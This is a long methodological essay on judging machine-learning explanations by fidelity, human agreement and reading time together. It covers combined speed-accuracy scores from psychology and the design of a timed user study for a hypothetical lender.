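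Nobody needs to read all 10,000 descriptions, because a language model can read them first, discard the irrelevant ones and pass the rest to a person. If it passes on 2%, the person has 200 to read, and long descriptions take only four hours more than short ones. They are worth the extra time if they are noticeably more accurate. Carlson's method filters features in a similar way, but with a statistical test instead of a model. In one survey experiment, only 162 of the 5,420 features tested went on to be described.

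This objection is largely right, so an evaluator should count only the time spent on descriptions that reach a person. But the number that reach a person also depends on the descriptions. If someone is looking for features connected with food poisoning, "Text about food" would probably be escalated, and so would every other feature with a similarly broad description. If short descriptions led to 1,000 escalations and long ones to 200, the reader would spend 5.6 hours on the short ones and 5 on the long ones, even though each short description takes less than a quarter as long to read.

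## How counting time can reverse a ranking

In the food-poisoning example, the short descriptions were quicker to read but took the reader more time in total. A developer can make the same kind of calculation for rules, weights and heatmaps. The numbers in this section are invented for illustration, except those attributed to a named study.

### From fidelity to human agreement

Fidelity shows how often an explanation matches the model when a computer applies it. A person will sometimes misapply it. Suppose that the model has two possible outputs, that the explanation has fidelity f, and that the reader applies it correctly with probability a. The reader can match the model by correctly applying an explanation that is right for this case. The reader can also match it by luck, by misapplying an explanation that is wrong. If the reader's mistakes are independent of the explanation's errors,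 then

agreement = fa + (1 − f)(1 − a)

| Explanation | Fidelity (f) | Applied correctly (a) | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | .95 | .80 | .76 + .01 = .77 |
| Simple | .88 | .95 | .836 + .006 = .84 |

The detailed explanation has the higher fidelity, but people predict the model better with the simple one.

By the same formula, raising fidelity by one point raises agreement by 2a − 1 points, and raising the reader's accuracy by one point raises it by 2f − 1. For the detailed explanation, those gains are 0.6 and 0.9 points, so its designer should make it easier to apply. If readers applied it correctly only half the time, raising fidelity would not change agreement.

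The two wordings of the loan rule both match the model on 87% of applications. If readers applied the plain wording correctly 98% of the time and the "unless" wording 85% of the time, their answers would match the model's on about 86% of applications with the plain wording and 76% with the "unless" wording.

Independence is a strong assumption. Readers who know the subject may notice when an explanation gives a silly answer and overrule it, which raises agreement. They may also follow an explanation more reliably where it is wrong, for instance if it is wrong because it oversimplifies. Let b be the probability that readers follow the explanation on the cases it gets wrong, and let a still be their overall rate. Then

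agreement = a + (1 − f)(1 − 2b)

For any value of b, agreement lies between .75 and .85 for the detailed explanation and between .83 and .93 for the simple one, so the simple explanation stays ahead in nearly every case. To match the simple explanation's .84, readers would have to overrule more than nine in ten of the detailed explanation's errors.

With more than two outputs, a misapplied explanation is less likely to give the right answer by luck. For nine equally likely alternatives, such as the book categories in Schmidt and Biessmann's study, the second term almost disappears. The formula also assumes the explanation makes a prediction for every case, so it does not suit a narrow anchor unless the evaluator adds a default prediction for the cases the anchor does not cover.

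### How much a correct prediction has to be worth

Suppose that people reach .92 agreement in 60 seconds with one explanation and .85 in 15 seconds with another. The slower explanation gives 7 more correct predictions per 100 cases and takes 4,500 more seconds, so each extra correct prediction costs

45 / (.92 − .85) ≈ 643 seconds

The slower explanation is worth using only if getting a prediction right instead of wrong is worth more than about 11 minutes of the reader's time. For a reader paid $30 an hour, that is $5.36. A hospital would probably pay this to get a diagnosis right, but a website sorting film reviews probably would not.

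The same calculation works on published results. In Colin and colleagues' leaf task, Saliency took 58 seconds longer in total than Grad-CAM and produced about half an extra correct prediction per person over 21 test pictures, so each extra correct prediction took roughly two more minutes. With about 30 people per method, a gap of two percentage points in accuracy could easily be chance, in which case the extra minute did not improve predictions.

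The 643-second figure assumes a fixed number of cases, after which the reader does something else. A reader with an endless queue would spend the saved time on more cases. The faster explanation then gives 3.4 correct predictions a minute and the slower one 0.92, so the faster one wins easily if errors cost nothing. If each correct prediction gains one point and each wrong one loses c points, the slower explanation earns more per minute when

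(.92 − .08c) / 60 > (.85 − .15c) / 15

This holds when c is more than about 4.8. A developer therefore needs to know how much harm an error does and whether cases are waiting.

### Learning an explanation once and using it many times

A global explanation, which describes the whole model, often takes a long time to learn but is quick to use afterwards. A local explanation needs less preparation, but the user has to read a new one for every case.

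Suppose a global explanation takes 1,200 seconds to learn and 5 seconds per case, and local explanations take 60 seconds to learn and 12 seconds per case. If people are equally accurate with both, the global explanation takes less total time once the number of cases exceeds

(1,200 − 60) / (12 − 5) ≈ 163

| Cases | Global explanation (seconds) | Local explanations (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,300 | 300 |
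| 163 | 2,015 | 2,016 |
| 1,000 | 6,200 | 12,060 |

An experiment with 20 test cases, like Baer and colleagues' study of line graphs, would make the global explanation look more than four times as slow. But a fraud analyst who reviews thousands of payments would finish in about half the time with it. An experiment that left out the learning time would make the global explanation look faster, even though it would be slower for someone who uses the model only occasionally.

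The break-even point also depends on how long the explanation stays valid. If the bank retrains its model after every 100 cases and users have to learn a new global explanation each time, the local explanations always take less time.

### The speed–accuracy trade-off

All of these calculations treat a person's speed and accuracy as fixed, but people can usually trade one for the other. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first demonstration of this in a choice task to a 1911 experiment by Henmon, in which people judged which of two lines was longer. When Henmon grouped the answers by how long they took, accuracy varied systematically with time.

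Most current theories explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy with a threshold. A person gathers evidence bit by bit, some of it misleading, and answers when the evidence for one option reaches the threshold. Raising the threshold makes answers slower, but misleading evidence is less likely to decide them because it tends to average out. A person's average time and accuracy are therefore only one of many pairs that the same person could have produced by being more or less careful.

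A harder task usually makes people both slower and less accurate. *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* (Vandierendonck, 2021) explains that when people change only how careful they are, speed and accuracy move in opposite directions. An explanation that leads to faster answers but more mistakes may therefore be just as hard to understand as its rival, and people may hurry simply because it looks easy. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* adds that individuals and groups differ in how they balance speed against accuracy, so neither measure alone captures ability.

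How careful people chose to be probably affected the results of several studies described earlier. Lage and colleagues, for example, told participants to put accuracy first. Zafar and colleagues' workers were slower and more accurate on plain-text film reviews than Schmidt and Biessmann's. The reviews and the workers differed, but much of the gap could come from how careful the workers decided to be.

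### Reporting both quantities

Plotting agreement against time for every explanation is the least restrictive way to report the results. One explanation dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A developer can discard the dominated explanations without deciding how to weigh time against agreement.

In Amarasinghe and colleagues' fraud experiment, analysts who saw the model's score without an explanation had the lowest dollar regret (8.9%) and the shortest published time (51.3 seconds). That display therefore dominates the other six, since it is better on both measures. If accuracy replaces regret, two other displays are also undominated: the score with LIME (83.2% in 57.7 seconds) and the score with randomly chosen features (82.7% in 56.3 seconds). The display with random features qualifies only if a difference of half a percentage point is real, so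 the plot needs error bars.

Among the options that remain, more agreement always costs more time, and the plot can't show which one to choose. Evaluators can narrow the choice by measuring agreement under a time limit that matches the real setting. Without a limit, people tend to answer once they feel confident, so the data contain little about how well they would do in a hurry, as *Bayesian adaptive model estimation to solve the speed accuracy tradeoff problem* points out. Several limits show more than one:

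| Time limit (seconds) | Agreement with a short rule | Agreement with a detailed list of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | .75 | .55 |
| 20 | .84 | .70 |
| 40 | .86 | .85 |
| 60 | .86 | .92 |

In this example, the short rule is better for anyone with less than about 40 seconds. An experiment that tested only a 60-second limit would not show this, because the list of weights would rank first.

Time pressure has changed a comparison of this kind. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared different ways of giving people an AI's advice. Under time pressure, showing the advice before people decided became significantly faster than showing it afterwards. However, a time limit that is too short forces people to guess, which makes all explanations look equally bad.

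If the evaluator can state what a correct prediction is worth, one number is enough. With v as that value in seconds, t as the time per case, L as the learning time and n as the number of cases,

net value per case = v × agreement − t − L/n

For the 60-second and 15-second explanations, with no learning time, a value v of 300 seconds gives 216 for the slower explanation and 240 for the faster one. A v of 900 seconds reverses the ranking, with 768 for the slower explanation and 750 for the faster one. Because v is often a guess, an evaluator can instead report the break-even value of 643 seconds. Users who don't know their exact v will often know whether it is above or below that.

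Participants also need to know how much time counts relative to accuracy, or they will choose their own balance between the two. *The usefulness and precision of active manipulation of speed-accuracy trade-offs*, a conference abstract, proposes giving people points for correct answers, deducting points for wrong ones and asking them to score as many as possible in a fixed time. This replaces the usual instruction to be both fast and accurate, which leaves people to decide which matters more. However, participants still have to work out the best balance for themselves.

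### Combined scores from psychology

Experimental psychologists often measure both response time and proportion correct for each condition, and have devised several ways to combine them. In the formulas below, p is the proportion correct, which in a forward simulation task would be human agreement.

| Score | Formula | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse efficiency | time on correct answers / p | Lower |
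| Rate-correct | p / time on all answers | Higher |
| Linear integrated speed-accuracy | time on correct answers + (1 − p) × (Sₜ / Sₑ) | Lower |
| Balanced integration | z(p) − z(time on correct answers) | Higher |

In the third formula, Sₜ and Sₑ are the standard deviations of one person's times and errors. They convert errors into seconds so that errors and times can be added. In the fourth, z is the number of standard deviations a result is above or below the average for the whole experiment. Researchers calculate each score for every person in every condition and then compare the averages.

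Suppose four people use two explanations, and the times are for correct answers:

| Person | A: seconds | A: agreement | B: seconds | B: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | .95 | 14 | .80 |
| 2 | 30 | .90 | 24 | .75 |
| 3 | 40 | .95 | 32 | .85 |
| 4 | 50 | .90 | 42 | .80 |
| Average | 35 | .925 | 28 | .80 |

The average inverse efficiency score (lower is better) is 38.0 for A and 34.9 for B, so B ranks first. On the same data, the average balanced integration score is 0.59 for A and −0.59 for B, so A ranks first.

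The two formulas can rank the same explanations differently because each implies a different limit on how many seconds an extra correct prediction is worth. In this table, A takes 7 more seconds and gives .125 more agreement, which is 56 seconds per extra correct prediction. Inverse efficiency favours the slower explanation only if that figure is less than the faster one's time per correct prediction, which is about 28 / .80 = 35 seconds. Balanced integration favours it if the figure is less than the standard deviation of the times divided by the standard deviation of the agreement figures, which is 11.3 / 0.070, or about 162 seconds. Neither formula takes as an input how much time a correct prediction is actually worth, which could be any number of seconds.

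Inverse efficiency has a sensible interpretation here if cases are endless and errors do no harm. Another correct prediction then always takes about 35 seconds with B, so nobody should spend 56 seconds on one. But people rarely use the score for this reason.

### Known faults of the combined scores

In *Telephone Games*, Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk (2026) traced the history of the inverse efficiency score and found that nobody had validated it before it became popular. Researchers usually credit it to a 1978 book chapter by Townsend and Ashby that does not contain the formula. Townsend and Ashby's 1983 book uses it in one graph, for illustration. Christie named the score in the 1990s.

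In most of the 2023 papers that gave a reason for using the inverse efficiency score, the aim was to correct for the speed–accuracy trade-off or to measure performance more fully. Liesefeld and colleagues argue that the score does neither well. When they simulated two conditions that differed only in how careful people were, with error rates below 10%, the score still differed between the conditions, in the same direction as the response times. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* reports a similar result in real data on people's sense of number, where the score was much more closely related to response time than to accuracy.

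Inverse efficiency also penalises errors unevenly. According to Bruyer and Brysbaert (2011), in *Combining Speed and Accuracy in Cognitive Psychology*, dividing by the proportion correct multiplies the time by 1.1 at an accuracy of .90, by 1.4 at .70 and by 1.7 at .60. The division also adds noise. In a large dataset on French word recognition, word frequency explained 33% of the variation in response times but only 12% in inverse efficiency. Bruyer and Brysbaert advise against using the score when accuracy is below .90, which would rule it out for most of the explanation studies described so far, including every condition in the film-review and line-graph experiments.

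The rate-correct score is the reciprocal of inverse efficiency if both use the same times, so it shares most of these faults. Neither score handles guessing well. Someone who answers at random in one second and is right half the time has an inverse efficiency of 1 / 0.5 = 2 seconds, better than anyone in the table above. The information transfer rate avoids this problem by giving random answers zero bits.

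The other two scores add time and accuracy instead of dividing one by the other, and researchers disagree about which is better. Vandierendonck prefers the linear integrated score, which he designed, but he found in simulations that it behaved almost the same as balanced integration and that neither reliably removed the effects of the speed-accuracy trade-off. However, a later version of his simulation files, *Simulation of integrated speed-accuracy measures when speed-accuracy trade-off is present*, corrects errors in the scripts for balanced integration. Liesefeld and colleagues consider balanced integration, which Liesefeld helped to design, the most promising option, though not a perfect one.

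A more serious problem with using balanced integration to choose between explanations is that adding a third can change the order of the first two, because the score compares each result with the rest of the experiment. Suppose the same four people also used a misleading explanation, C, in 17, 27, 36 and 46 seconds, and were right 40% of the time. Agreement now varies much more across the experiment, and the number of seconds that offsets one correct prediction falls from 162 to 49. B's score becomes 0.72 and A's 0.65, so B now ranks above A, although nobody's results with A or B have changed.

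This is often acceptable to psychologists, who want to know whether two conditions differ once they have set aside how careful people were. Combined scores can help with that. *Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching* (Vandierendonck, 2018) reports that, across 13 experiments, three of the scores efficiently detected differences that were present in either speed or accuracy. A developer also needs to know how much time a gain in accuracy is worth, which a formula that weights the two equally by default cannot determine.

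Evaluators may also be tempted to try a combined score after the separate results disappoint them. Liesefeld and colleagues warn that this raises the risk of a false positive, because each additional analysis is another chance to find a difference by luck. An evaluator using one of these scores should choose it before seeing the data and publish agreement and time alongside it.

### A minimum fidelity before comparing time

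Counting time invites the objection that a fast but unfaithful explanation should never win. The table below shows how one could.

| Explanation | Fidelity | Applied correctly | Human agreement | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | .97 | .78 | .76 | 70 |
| Medium | .91 | .93 | .85 | 30 |
| Short | .70 | .99 | .70 | 4 |

The long explanation ranks first on fidelity, and the short one on speed and inverse efficiency. Weighing time against correct predictions also favours the short explanation over the medium one if a correct prediction is worth less than about 166 seconds. An evaluator who accepts the objection can set a minimum fidelity, such as .85, and compare agreement and time only among the explanations that reach it. This excludes the short explanation, and the medium one dominates the long one on those two measures.

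For forward simulation, human agreement already reflects low fidelity, since even a perfect reader of the short explanation would match the model only 70% of the time. The minimum is therefore arguably unnecessary, provided that the penalty for a wrong prediction includes all the harm that a wrong explanation does. If that penalty is small, 70% agreement in four seconds may be a reasonable choice. But a lender that gives an applicant a false reason for a rejection may break the law, no matter how quickly the applicant reads it.

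The argument fails completely when people do a different task, such as labelling reviews or approving payments. An explanation can then save time and even improve decisions while misdescribing the model, and measurements of time and accuracy would not show the error.

Users can't be relied on to notice faulty explanations either. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people estimated ages from photographs with the help of a model. Faulty explanations did not significantly reduce their trust in its predictions, although the study was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. On a seven-point scale, they rated good explanations 5.37 and random ones 4.71. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), a study of 327 people, found that trust depended most on the system's accuracy and that the trust people reported differed from how they acted. A questionnaire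 about trust would therefore be a poor substitute for a fidelity test.

People sometimes notice that an explanation is inaccurate, but noticing can lead to other mistakes. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), participants checked a system's answers to questions about videos. They rated inaccurate explanations as less useful, but these explanations also led them to reject correct answers.

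The agreement formula helps with choosing the minimum. To reach human agreement of at least g with readers who apply the explanation correctly with probability a (where a is more than half), fidelity must be at least

f = (g + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

If readers are right 95% of the time, an explanation needs a fidelity of at least .89 to meet a target of .85. If they are right only 85% of the time, the minimum rises to 1, so only an explanation without errors would meet the target. Experiments with people give less guidance so far, and Baer and colleagues place their threshold in a range too wide to set a standard.

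The minimum has to name a fidelity score and allow for sampling error. An explanation that matches the model on 90 of 100 held-out instances has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so its true fidelity could be below .85. With 1,000 instances, the margin is about 2 points. The explanation should also reach the minimum for each important group of cases, as well as on average. In Dai and colleagues' hypothetical hospital, an average over all patients could have hidden the misleading explanations for women.

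## How to run a comparison that measures both

After choosing a fidelity score, an evaluator still needs to record people's answers and how long they take, using the same explanations and cases. Suppose a lender wants to compare the loan rule with a list of weights, both as explanations of the model it uses to decide loans. (The lender's figures are invented.) Several design choices could accidentally determine which explanation wins, so the lender should settle them before recruiting anyone.

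### Purpose, task and decision rule

The lender should start by writing down who will use the explanation and for what, because the task follows from that.

- Forward simulation suits someone who needs to know what the model will do, such as a broker advising people before they apply. Human agreement and fidelity are then on the same scale, so the lender can see how much of an explanation's fidelity readers manage to use.
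- A search for model errors suits a developer or an auditor. Participants see the output with the explanation and judge whether the output is wrong.
- The real decision suits staff who act on the model's advice. It costs the most to test, but it directly measures the accuracy and time that the lender cares about.

A ranking of explanations on one task may not hold on another. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) showed 340 online participants explanations of models that classified wines and mushrooms. The explanations were decision trees, weights or a mixture of the two. With the explanation on the screen, people correctly predicted the mushroom model's output in 79% of cases with trees and 66% with weights. Trees had no significant advantage when people had to change one feature so that the model would give the other answer. For the wine model, people did better at this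 second task with weights (44%) than with trees (27%).

Automatic scores can reduce the number of explanations that people have to test. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi et al., 2025), a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends checking consistency, plausibility (whether the explanation matches what an expert would point to) and fidelity before involving medical experts. Filtering by plausibility is risky because it would reject a faithful explanation of a flawed model, such as the hypothetical hospital model that relied on postcodes. The lender should filter by a minimum fidelity score instead.

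The lender should also state in advance how it will weigh time against accuracy. Suppose it values a correct prediction at 300 seconds, expects each broker to handle 500 cases, and sets a minimum fidelity of .85. It will then choose the explanation with the highest net value per case. An explanation that saves 12 seconds per case is acceptable if it lowers agreement by less than 12 / 300 = .04. The lender can use a non-inferiority test, as Baer and colleagues did, to check whether the data rule out a loss of .04 or more. They registered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan before collecting data, and the lender should do the same. If it wants to use a combined score from psychology, it should name the score at this stage.

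### Test cases with a known fidelity

The lender should compute fidelity on the cases that participants will see, as well as on the full held-out set. Suppose the 1,000 held-out applications divide as follows:

| | Weights match the model | Weights don't match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule matches the model | 820 | 50 | 870 |
| Rule doesn't match | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

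For a test with 40 cases, the lender can draw 33 from the applications that both explanations get right, 4 that only the weights get right, 2 that only the rule gets right and 1 that both get wrong. The weights then match the model on 37 cases and the rule on 35, close to their true rates. If the lender instead drew all 40 cases at random, there would be about a one in four chance that the rule matched the model at least as often as the weights, and the human test would then not show the difference in fidelity.

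Bin Rawshan and colleagues instead chose cases so that every explanation matched the model 90% of the time. Keeping fidelity equal shows the effect of format alone, and the gap between trees and weights on the mushrooms still appeared. A developer choosing between two real methods should keep any difference in fidelity, because it is part of what the better method offers.

Forward simulation also needs a balance of correct and incorrect model outputs, as in the husky and fox tasks and in Hase and Bansal's study, so that participants can't score well by guessing the true label. A balanced set doesn't resemble the lender's usual applications, so the lender should report fidelity on both and reweight the human results to match the usual mix of correct and incorrect outputs.

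### Two control groups

Without a no-explanation control, the lender can't tell what people learned from the explanation and what they picked up from the examples.

People in the random-explanation control see explanations in the usual format but with incorrect content, such as real weights shuffled among the features. These take up as much of the screen as real explanations, so the control measures how much time people spend looking at an explanation when its content is useless. Like Schmidt and Biessmann's random highlights, it also tests whether the format alone helps. This control needs its own participants, because anyone who sees random explanations in half the cases may stop trusting the real ones. The lender should analyze the early cases separately, since people may soon learn to ignore random weights.

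### Keeping the model's output off the screen

Hase and Bansal point out that many explanations make forward simulation trivial because they reveal the model's output. LIME, for instance, displays a predicted probability. They therefore hid the explanations during the test, as Colin and colleagues did. The drawback for a timing study is that it would measure how long people take to remember an explanation, not how long they take to read it.

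The best format can depend on whether people are reading the explanation or remembering it. Bin Rawshan and colleagues mixed cases with and without the explanation on the screen. On the mushrooms, agreement was 79% with the tree and 64% without it. On the wines, it was 75% with the tree and 64% without it. With weights, the difference was not significant. A test from memory would therefore favour weights, but brokers will have the explanation in front of them, so the lender should leave it on the screen and remove only the parts that state the answer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues did this by hiding the total of the weights and not highlighting the branch of the tree that applied.

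Some explanations give away the output in their wording, such as "denied because the income is too low". *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) offers a correction for this:

1. Check whether someone who sees only the explanation, without the input, can predict the output. If so, the explanation leaks.
2. Calculate how much the explanation improves predictions, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations.
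3. Take the plain average of the two improvements, however many explanations are in each group.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. On those, agreement rises from 70% to 98%, and on the other 20 it falls from 70% to 66%. The overall gain is 21.6 points, but the adjusted gain is (28 − 4) / 2 = 12 points. In the paper, leakage does not count as a fault in an explanation, but it does affect the times, because copying an answer is quicker than working one out. The lender should therefore report times for the two groups separately.

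### The same screen for every explanation

Both explanations should appear in the same place, with the same type size, rounding and feature names, after tutorials of similar quality. Layout can affect results as much as the choice of method. Lago and colleagues describe a study of structured attention graphs, diagrams that explain image classifiers. People took 140% longer with these diagrams, while ordinary heatmaps did not change their response times. When the designers added interactive arrows to the diagrams, response times fell by 30% and accuracy rose by 30%. Comparing an early version of one method with a polished version of another would therefore be misleading.

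Comprehension checks can also distort the result. Baer and colleagues screened people before assigning them to a group. Hase and Bansal tested people on the explanation method they had been given, and dropped two who scored low. If the lender followed Hase and Bansal and the quiz on weights was harder, it would remove more weak readers from the weights group. The weights would then look easier to use than they are.

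### Starting and stopping the clock

The lender should log the time spent on the tutorial and practice separately from the time spent on the test cases. The first is the learning time L in the formula for net value, and the second is used to calculate the time per case t.

For each case, timing should start when both the application and the explanation have appeared, and stop when the participant answers. The participant's browser should measure the time, so that a slow connection doesn't add to it. Questions about confidence should go on the next page, after timing has stopped.

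Practice should continue until people's answers stop improving. In Baer and colleagues' study, even the group with fully faithful heatmaps was not reliably above chance until the seventh practice graph, so a study with five practice graphs would have timed people who were still learning. Each participant should see the test cases in a different random order, which spreads any later improvement across the cases. If the same people use both explanations, half should start with each to avoid the practice effects that complicated the fraud experiments.

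Baer and colleagues and Bin Rawshan and colleagues both paid participants a flat fee, which rewards rushing. The lender can instead base pay on its decision rule. If it values a correct prediction at 300 seconds and pays 6 cents for one, it should deduct 0.02 cents per second. Someone who is right 85% of the time and takes 20 seconds per case then earns an average of 5.1 − 0.4 = 4.7 cents per case, while someone who guesses in one second earns about 3 cents. Everyone should receive the same written instructions stating these amounts.

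The scheme works badly if the lender puts a low value on accuracy. If the lender valued a correct prediction at 60 seconds, each second would cost the participant 0.1 cents. The careful participant would earn 3.1 cents per case and the guesser 2.9, so participants would have little reason to read the explanation.

Online participants also get interrupted. The software can record when someone switches to another window and offer breaks between cases. A sensible rule is to keep the answer from an interrupted case, discard its time and report how often this happened. A cut-off at, say, 60 seconds would also remove slow readers who never left the screen.

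### What a long answer time means

Even a carefully measured time can be hard to interpret. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) measured time and accuracy, but not fidelity, for explanations of reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to collect rewards. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, a third for staying alive and the fourth for dying quickly.

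The 100 participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, and a hidden timer recorded how long they took. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last column gives the p-value for a difference in answer times between correct and wrong answers.

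| Explanation | Accuracy (%) | Correct against wrong: p |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0 | .900 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9 | .819 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7 | .029 |
| Heatmap of the game screen | 22.5 | .632 |

People who took more total time tended to be somewhat more accurate, but the correlation was weak (r = .325), with time accounting for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. Towers and colleagues write that people who thought for longer were not significantly more accurate. That seems to be a mistake, because a correlation of .325 is significant with 100 people (p ≈ .001).

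Correct answers took longer than wrong ones for only one method, the sentence describing the next action. Towers and colleagues suggest that people were more often right when they stopped to imagine how the action would serve each goal. The evidence for this is weak, because they ran four tests and a p-value of .029 would not be significant after correcting for that. Accuracy with this method was also near chance. If people who didn't know the goal picked evenly among the four goals, only about 20 of the 115 correct answers came from people who had worked it out, and the rest guessed correctly.

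A long interpretation time can therefore reflect either care or difficulty. A person who is slower than others may simply be more careful, as seems to have happened here. If the same people are slower with one explanation than with another, that explanation is probably harder to use, as with the extra concepts in the alien experiments. Confusion about the task, which several of the Ms. Pacman participants reported, can also lengthen the time, as can material such as video, which takes time to play.

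The lender can narrow down the cause by comparing times for right and wrong answers. If wrong answers take longer, people are probably struggling with the explanation. If wrong answers take less time, people are probably hurrying, possibly because of the pay or instructions.

### Analysing times and answers

Most answer times are short and a few are very long. Taking logarithms limits the influence of the long ones and turns differences into ratios, such as "16% longer". For participant i and case j, a suitable model is

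log tᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁ × explanation + β₂ × case number + pᵢ + cⱼ + error

Here "explanation" is 1 for the weights and 0 for the rule, pᵢ is how slow the participant generally is, and cⱼ is how slow the case generally is, whichever explanation is shown. β₂ is the effect of practice, and exp(β₁) is the typical time with the weights divided by the typical time with the rule. The same terms, without the error, can predict the log-odds that a participant's answer matches the model's output.

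Bin Rawshan and colleagues included the participant and the trial number in their analysis of accuracy, but not the individual case. Leaving out the case is risky when a study uses few cases, because one or two awkward ones could produce a difference that would disappear with a different set.

The lender should report the ordinary mean time as well as the ratio of typical times. The ratio alone is not enough for the decision rule, because the lender's total hours depend on the mean, which gives slow answers their full weight.

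The average time should include wrong answers, although Lage and colleagues and Lakkaraju and colleagues both averaged only the times for correct ones. Suppose people get 80 cases right in 20 seconds each and 20 cases wrong in 60 seconds each. The average for correct answers is 20 seconds, but the lender pays for an average of 28 seconds per case.

To claim that time reverses a fidelity ranking, the lender needs to show that both rankings are stable. It can do this with a bootstrap:

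1. Draw participants at random from the real sample, allowing repeats, until there are as many as before. Rank the explanations by time again.
2. Do the same with the held-out instances and rank the explanations by fidelity.
3. For each explanation, subtract the fidelity rank from the speed rank.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

Suppose one of five explanations ranks first on fidelity and fourth on speed, a difference of three. If the interval for that difference runs from 0 to 4, the data are still compatible with the explanation having the same rank on both.

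### How many people to recruit

For two separate groups, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, the lender needs roughly

people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

Suppose participants' average log times have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the lender wants to detect a 20% difference in time. Since log 1.2 is about 0.18, it needs 118 people per group. To detect a difference of 0.05 in agreement with a standard deviation of 0.18, the lender needs 203 people per group.

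The sample size here should be based on agreement. If a correct prediction is worth 300 seconds, a difference of .05 in agreement is worth 15 seconds per case, whereas a 20% difference in the time taken for a 20-second answer is 4 seconds.

The lender needs far fewer people if everyone uses both explanations, because each person's general speed then cancels out. The multiplier falls from 15.7 to 7.8, and the standard deviation is that of the differences between each person's results with the two explanations. If this is 0.3 for log time and 0.15 for agreement, 22 people are enough for time and 71 for agreement. But what people learn about the model from one explanation will help them with the other, so the lender would need a second model, just as Ribeiro and colleagues used a different data set for each method.

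These numbers depend heavily on the assumed spread. A study that underestimated the spread by as much as Baer and colleagues did for fully faithful heatmaps would need 88% more people.

### Cheaper substitutes

A pilot with ten people per explanation can reveal confusing instructions and give a rough idea of how much interpretation times vary. It can't rank the explanations by time unless the difference is very large. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in log time, two equally quick explanations could appear to differ by 50% by chance.

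Pilots can also show how people read explanations. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud and identified seven strategies. Some students multiplied and added the weights, while others looked only at each weight's sign and how high the feature's value was. Thinking aloud probably slows people down, so these sessions are a poor way to measure interpretation time.

The length of an explanation is easy to measure, but it predicts reading time poorly across formats. Bin Rawshan and colleagues offer a more detailed alternative called CoXAM, a computer model of a reader. The simulated reader chooses between strategies by weighing their likely success against the time they take. Each item read takes one second, and each mental calculation takes two. On the wines, CoXAM predicted 9.1 seconds for following a tree and 11.1 seconds for judging by the weights.

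The researchers say that they did not aim to match people's times precisely, and those figures were derived from the model's assumptions rather than measured. The model's accuracy in forward simulation correlated with people's at .91 across 12 conditions, but only after the researchers had fitted the model to each participant's answers. It can help researchers choose which explanations to test, but it has yet to predict the results of a new experiment.

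In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) replaced human participants with language models that accept images as well as text. They gave adapted versions of five human studies to 14 models and tested whether the models ranked the explanations as people had. In the loan study, they tested whether plans that required bigger changes got lower ratings.

| What the participants did | Average rank correlation | Models with a positive correlation |
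|---|---|---|
| Learned a rule from explained examples | .71 | 13 of 14 |
| Predicted incomes with or without AI advice | .67 | 14 of 14 |
| Rated how likely they were to see a recommended film | .76 | 14 of 14 |
| Improved a model by editing its training data | .57 | 12 of 14 |
| Rated plans for getting a loan after a rejection | .51 | 14 of 14 |

The models reproduced the broad order of the explanations fairly well, but the counts in the last column make the agreement look stronger than it is. The studies on learning a rule, predicting incomes and improving a model had only three conditions each, and a random order of three gives a positive correlation half the time. Some of the differences between people's scores were also small. In the rule-learning study, people scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, yet Kenny and colleagues treated that order as fixed. In a further test with short biographies,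 the models did so well unaided that explanations could not help much.

Kenny and colleagues recommend about 100 responses per comparison as a starting point. At that size, a model recovered about 93% of the pairwise orderings in its own full results. This figure measures how stable the model's ranking is, not whether people would agree with it.

Simulated participants cannot yet supply reading times. None of the five studies had time as its outcome. A language model's response time depends on its hardware and how much text it writes, so it doesn't correspond to the time a person spends looking back and forth between a rule and an application. An evaluator could ask a model to estimate how many seconds a person would take, or count the words in the model's reasoning, but would first have to check these figures against times measured with people. For now, simulated participants are best used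 to discard weak candidates before the timed experiment. Kenny and colleagues also present them as a complement to user testing.

### What to report

Lago and colleagues propose a scorecard that describes an explanation method, its intended users and its limits alongside its measured results. The lender could report its experiment in a similar way, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Item | Loan example |
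|---|---|
| Task | Forward simulation, with the explanation on screen and the output hidden |
| Decision rule, fixed in advance | 300 seconds per correct prediction, 500 cases per user, minimum fidelity .85 |
| Fidelity (agreement with the model) | Rule 87%, weights 92% of 1,000 held-out cases; 35 and 37 of the 40 test cases |
| Participants | 203 for each explanation, 100 in each control group |
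| Learning time | Rule 90 seconds, weights 240 |
| Mean time per case | Rule 14 seconds (13 if right, 19 if wrong); weights 26 (24 if right, 35 if wrong) |
| Human agreement | Rule .84, weights .82 |
| Controls | No explanation: .68 in 11 seconds; random weights: .66 in 17 seconds |
| Interruptions | 2% of times discarded, all answers kept |
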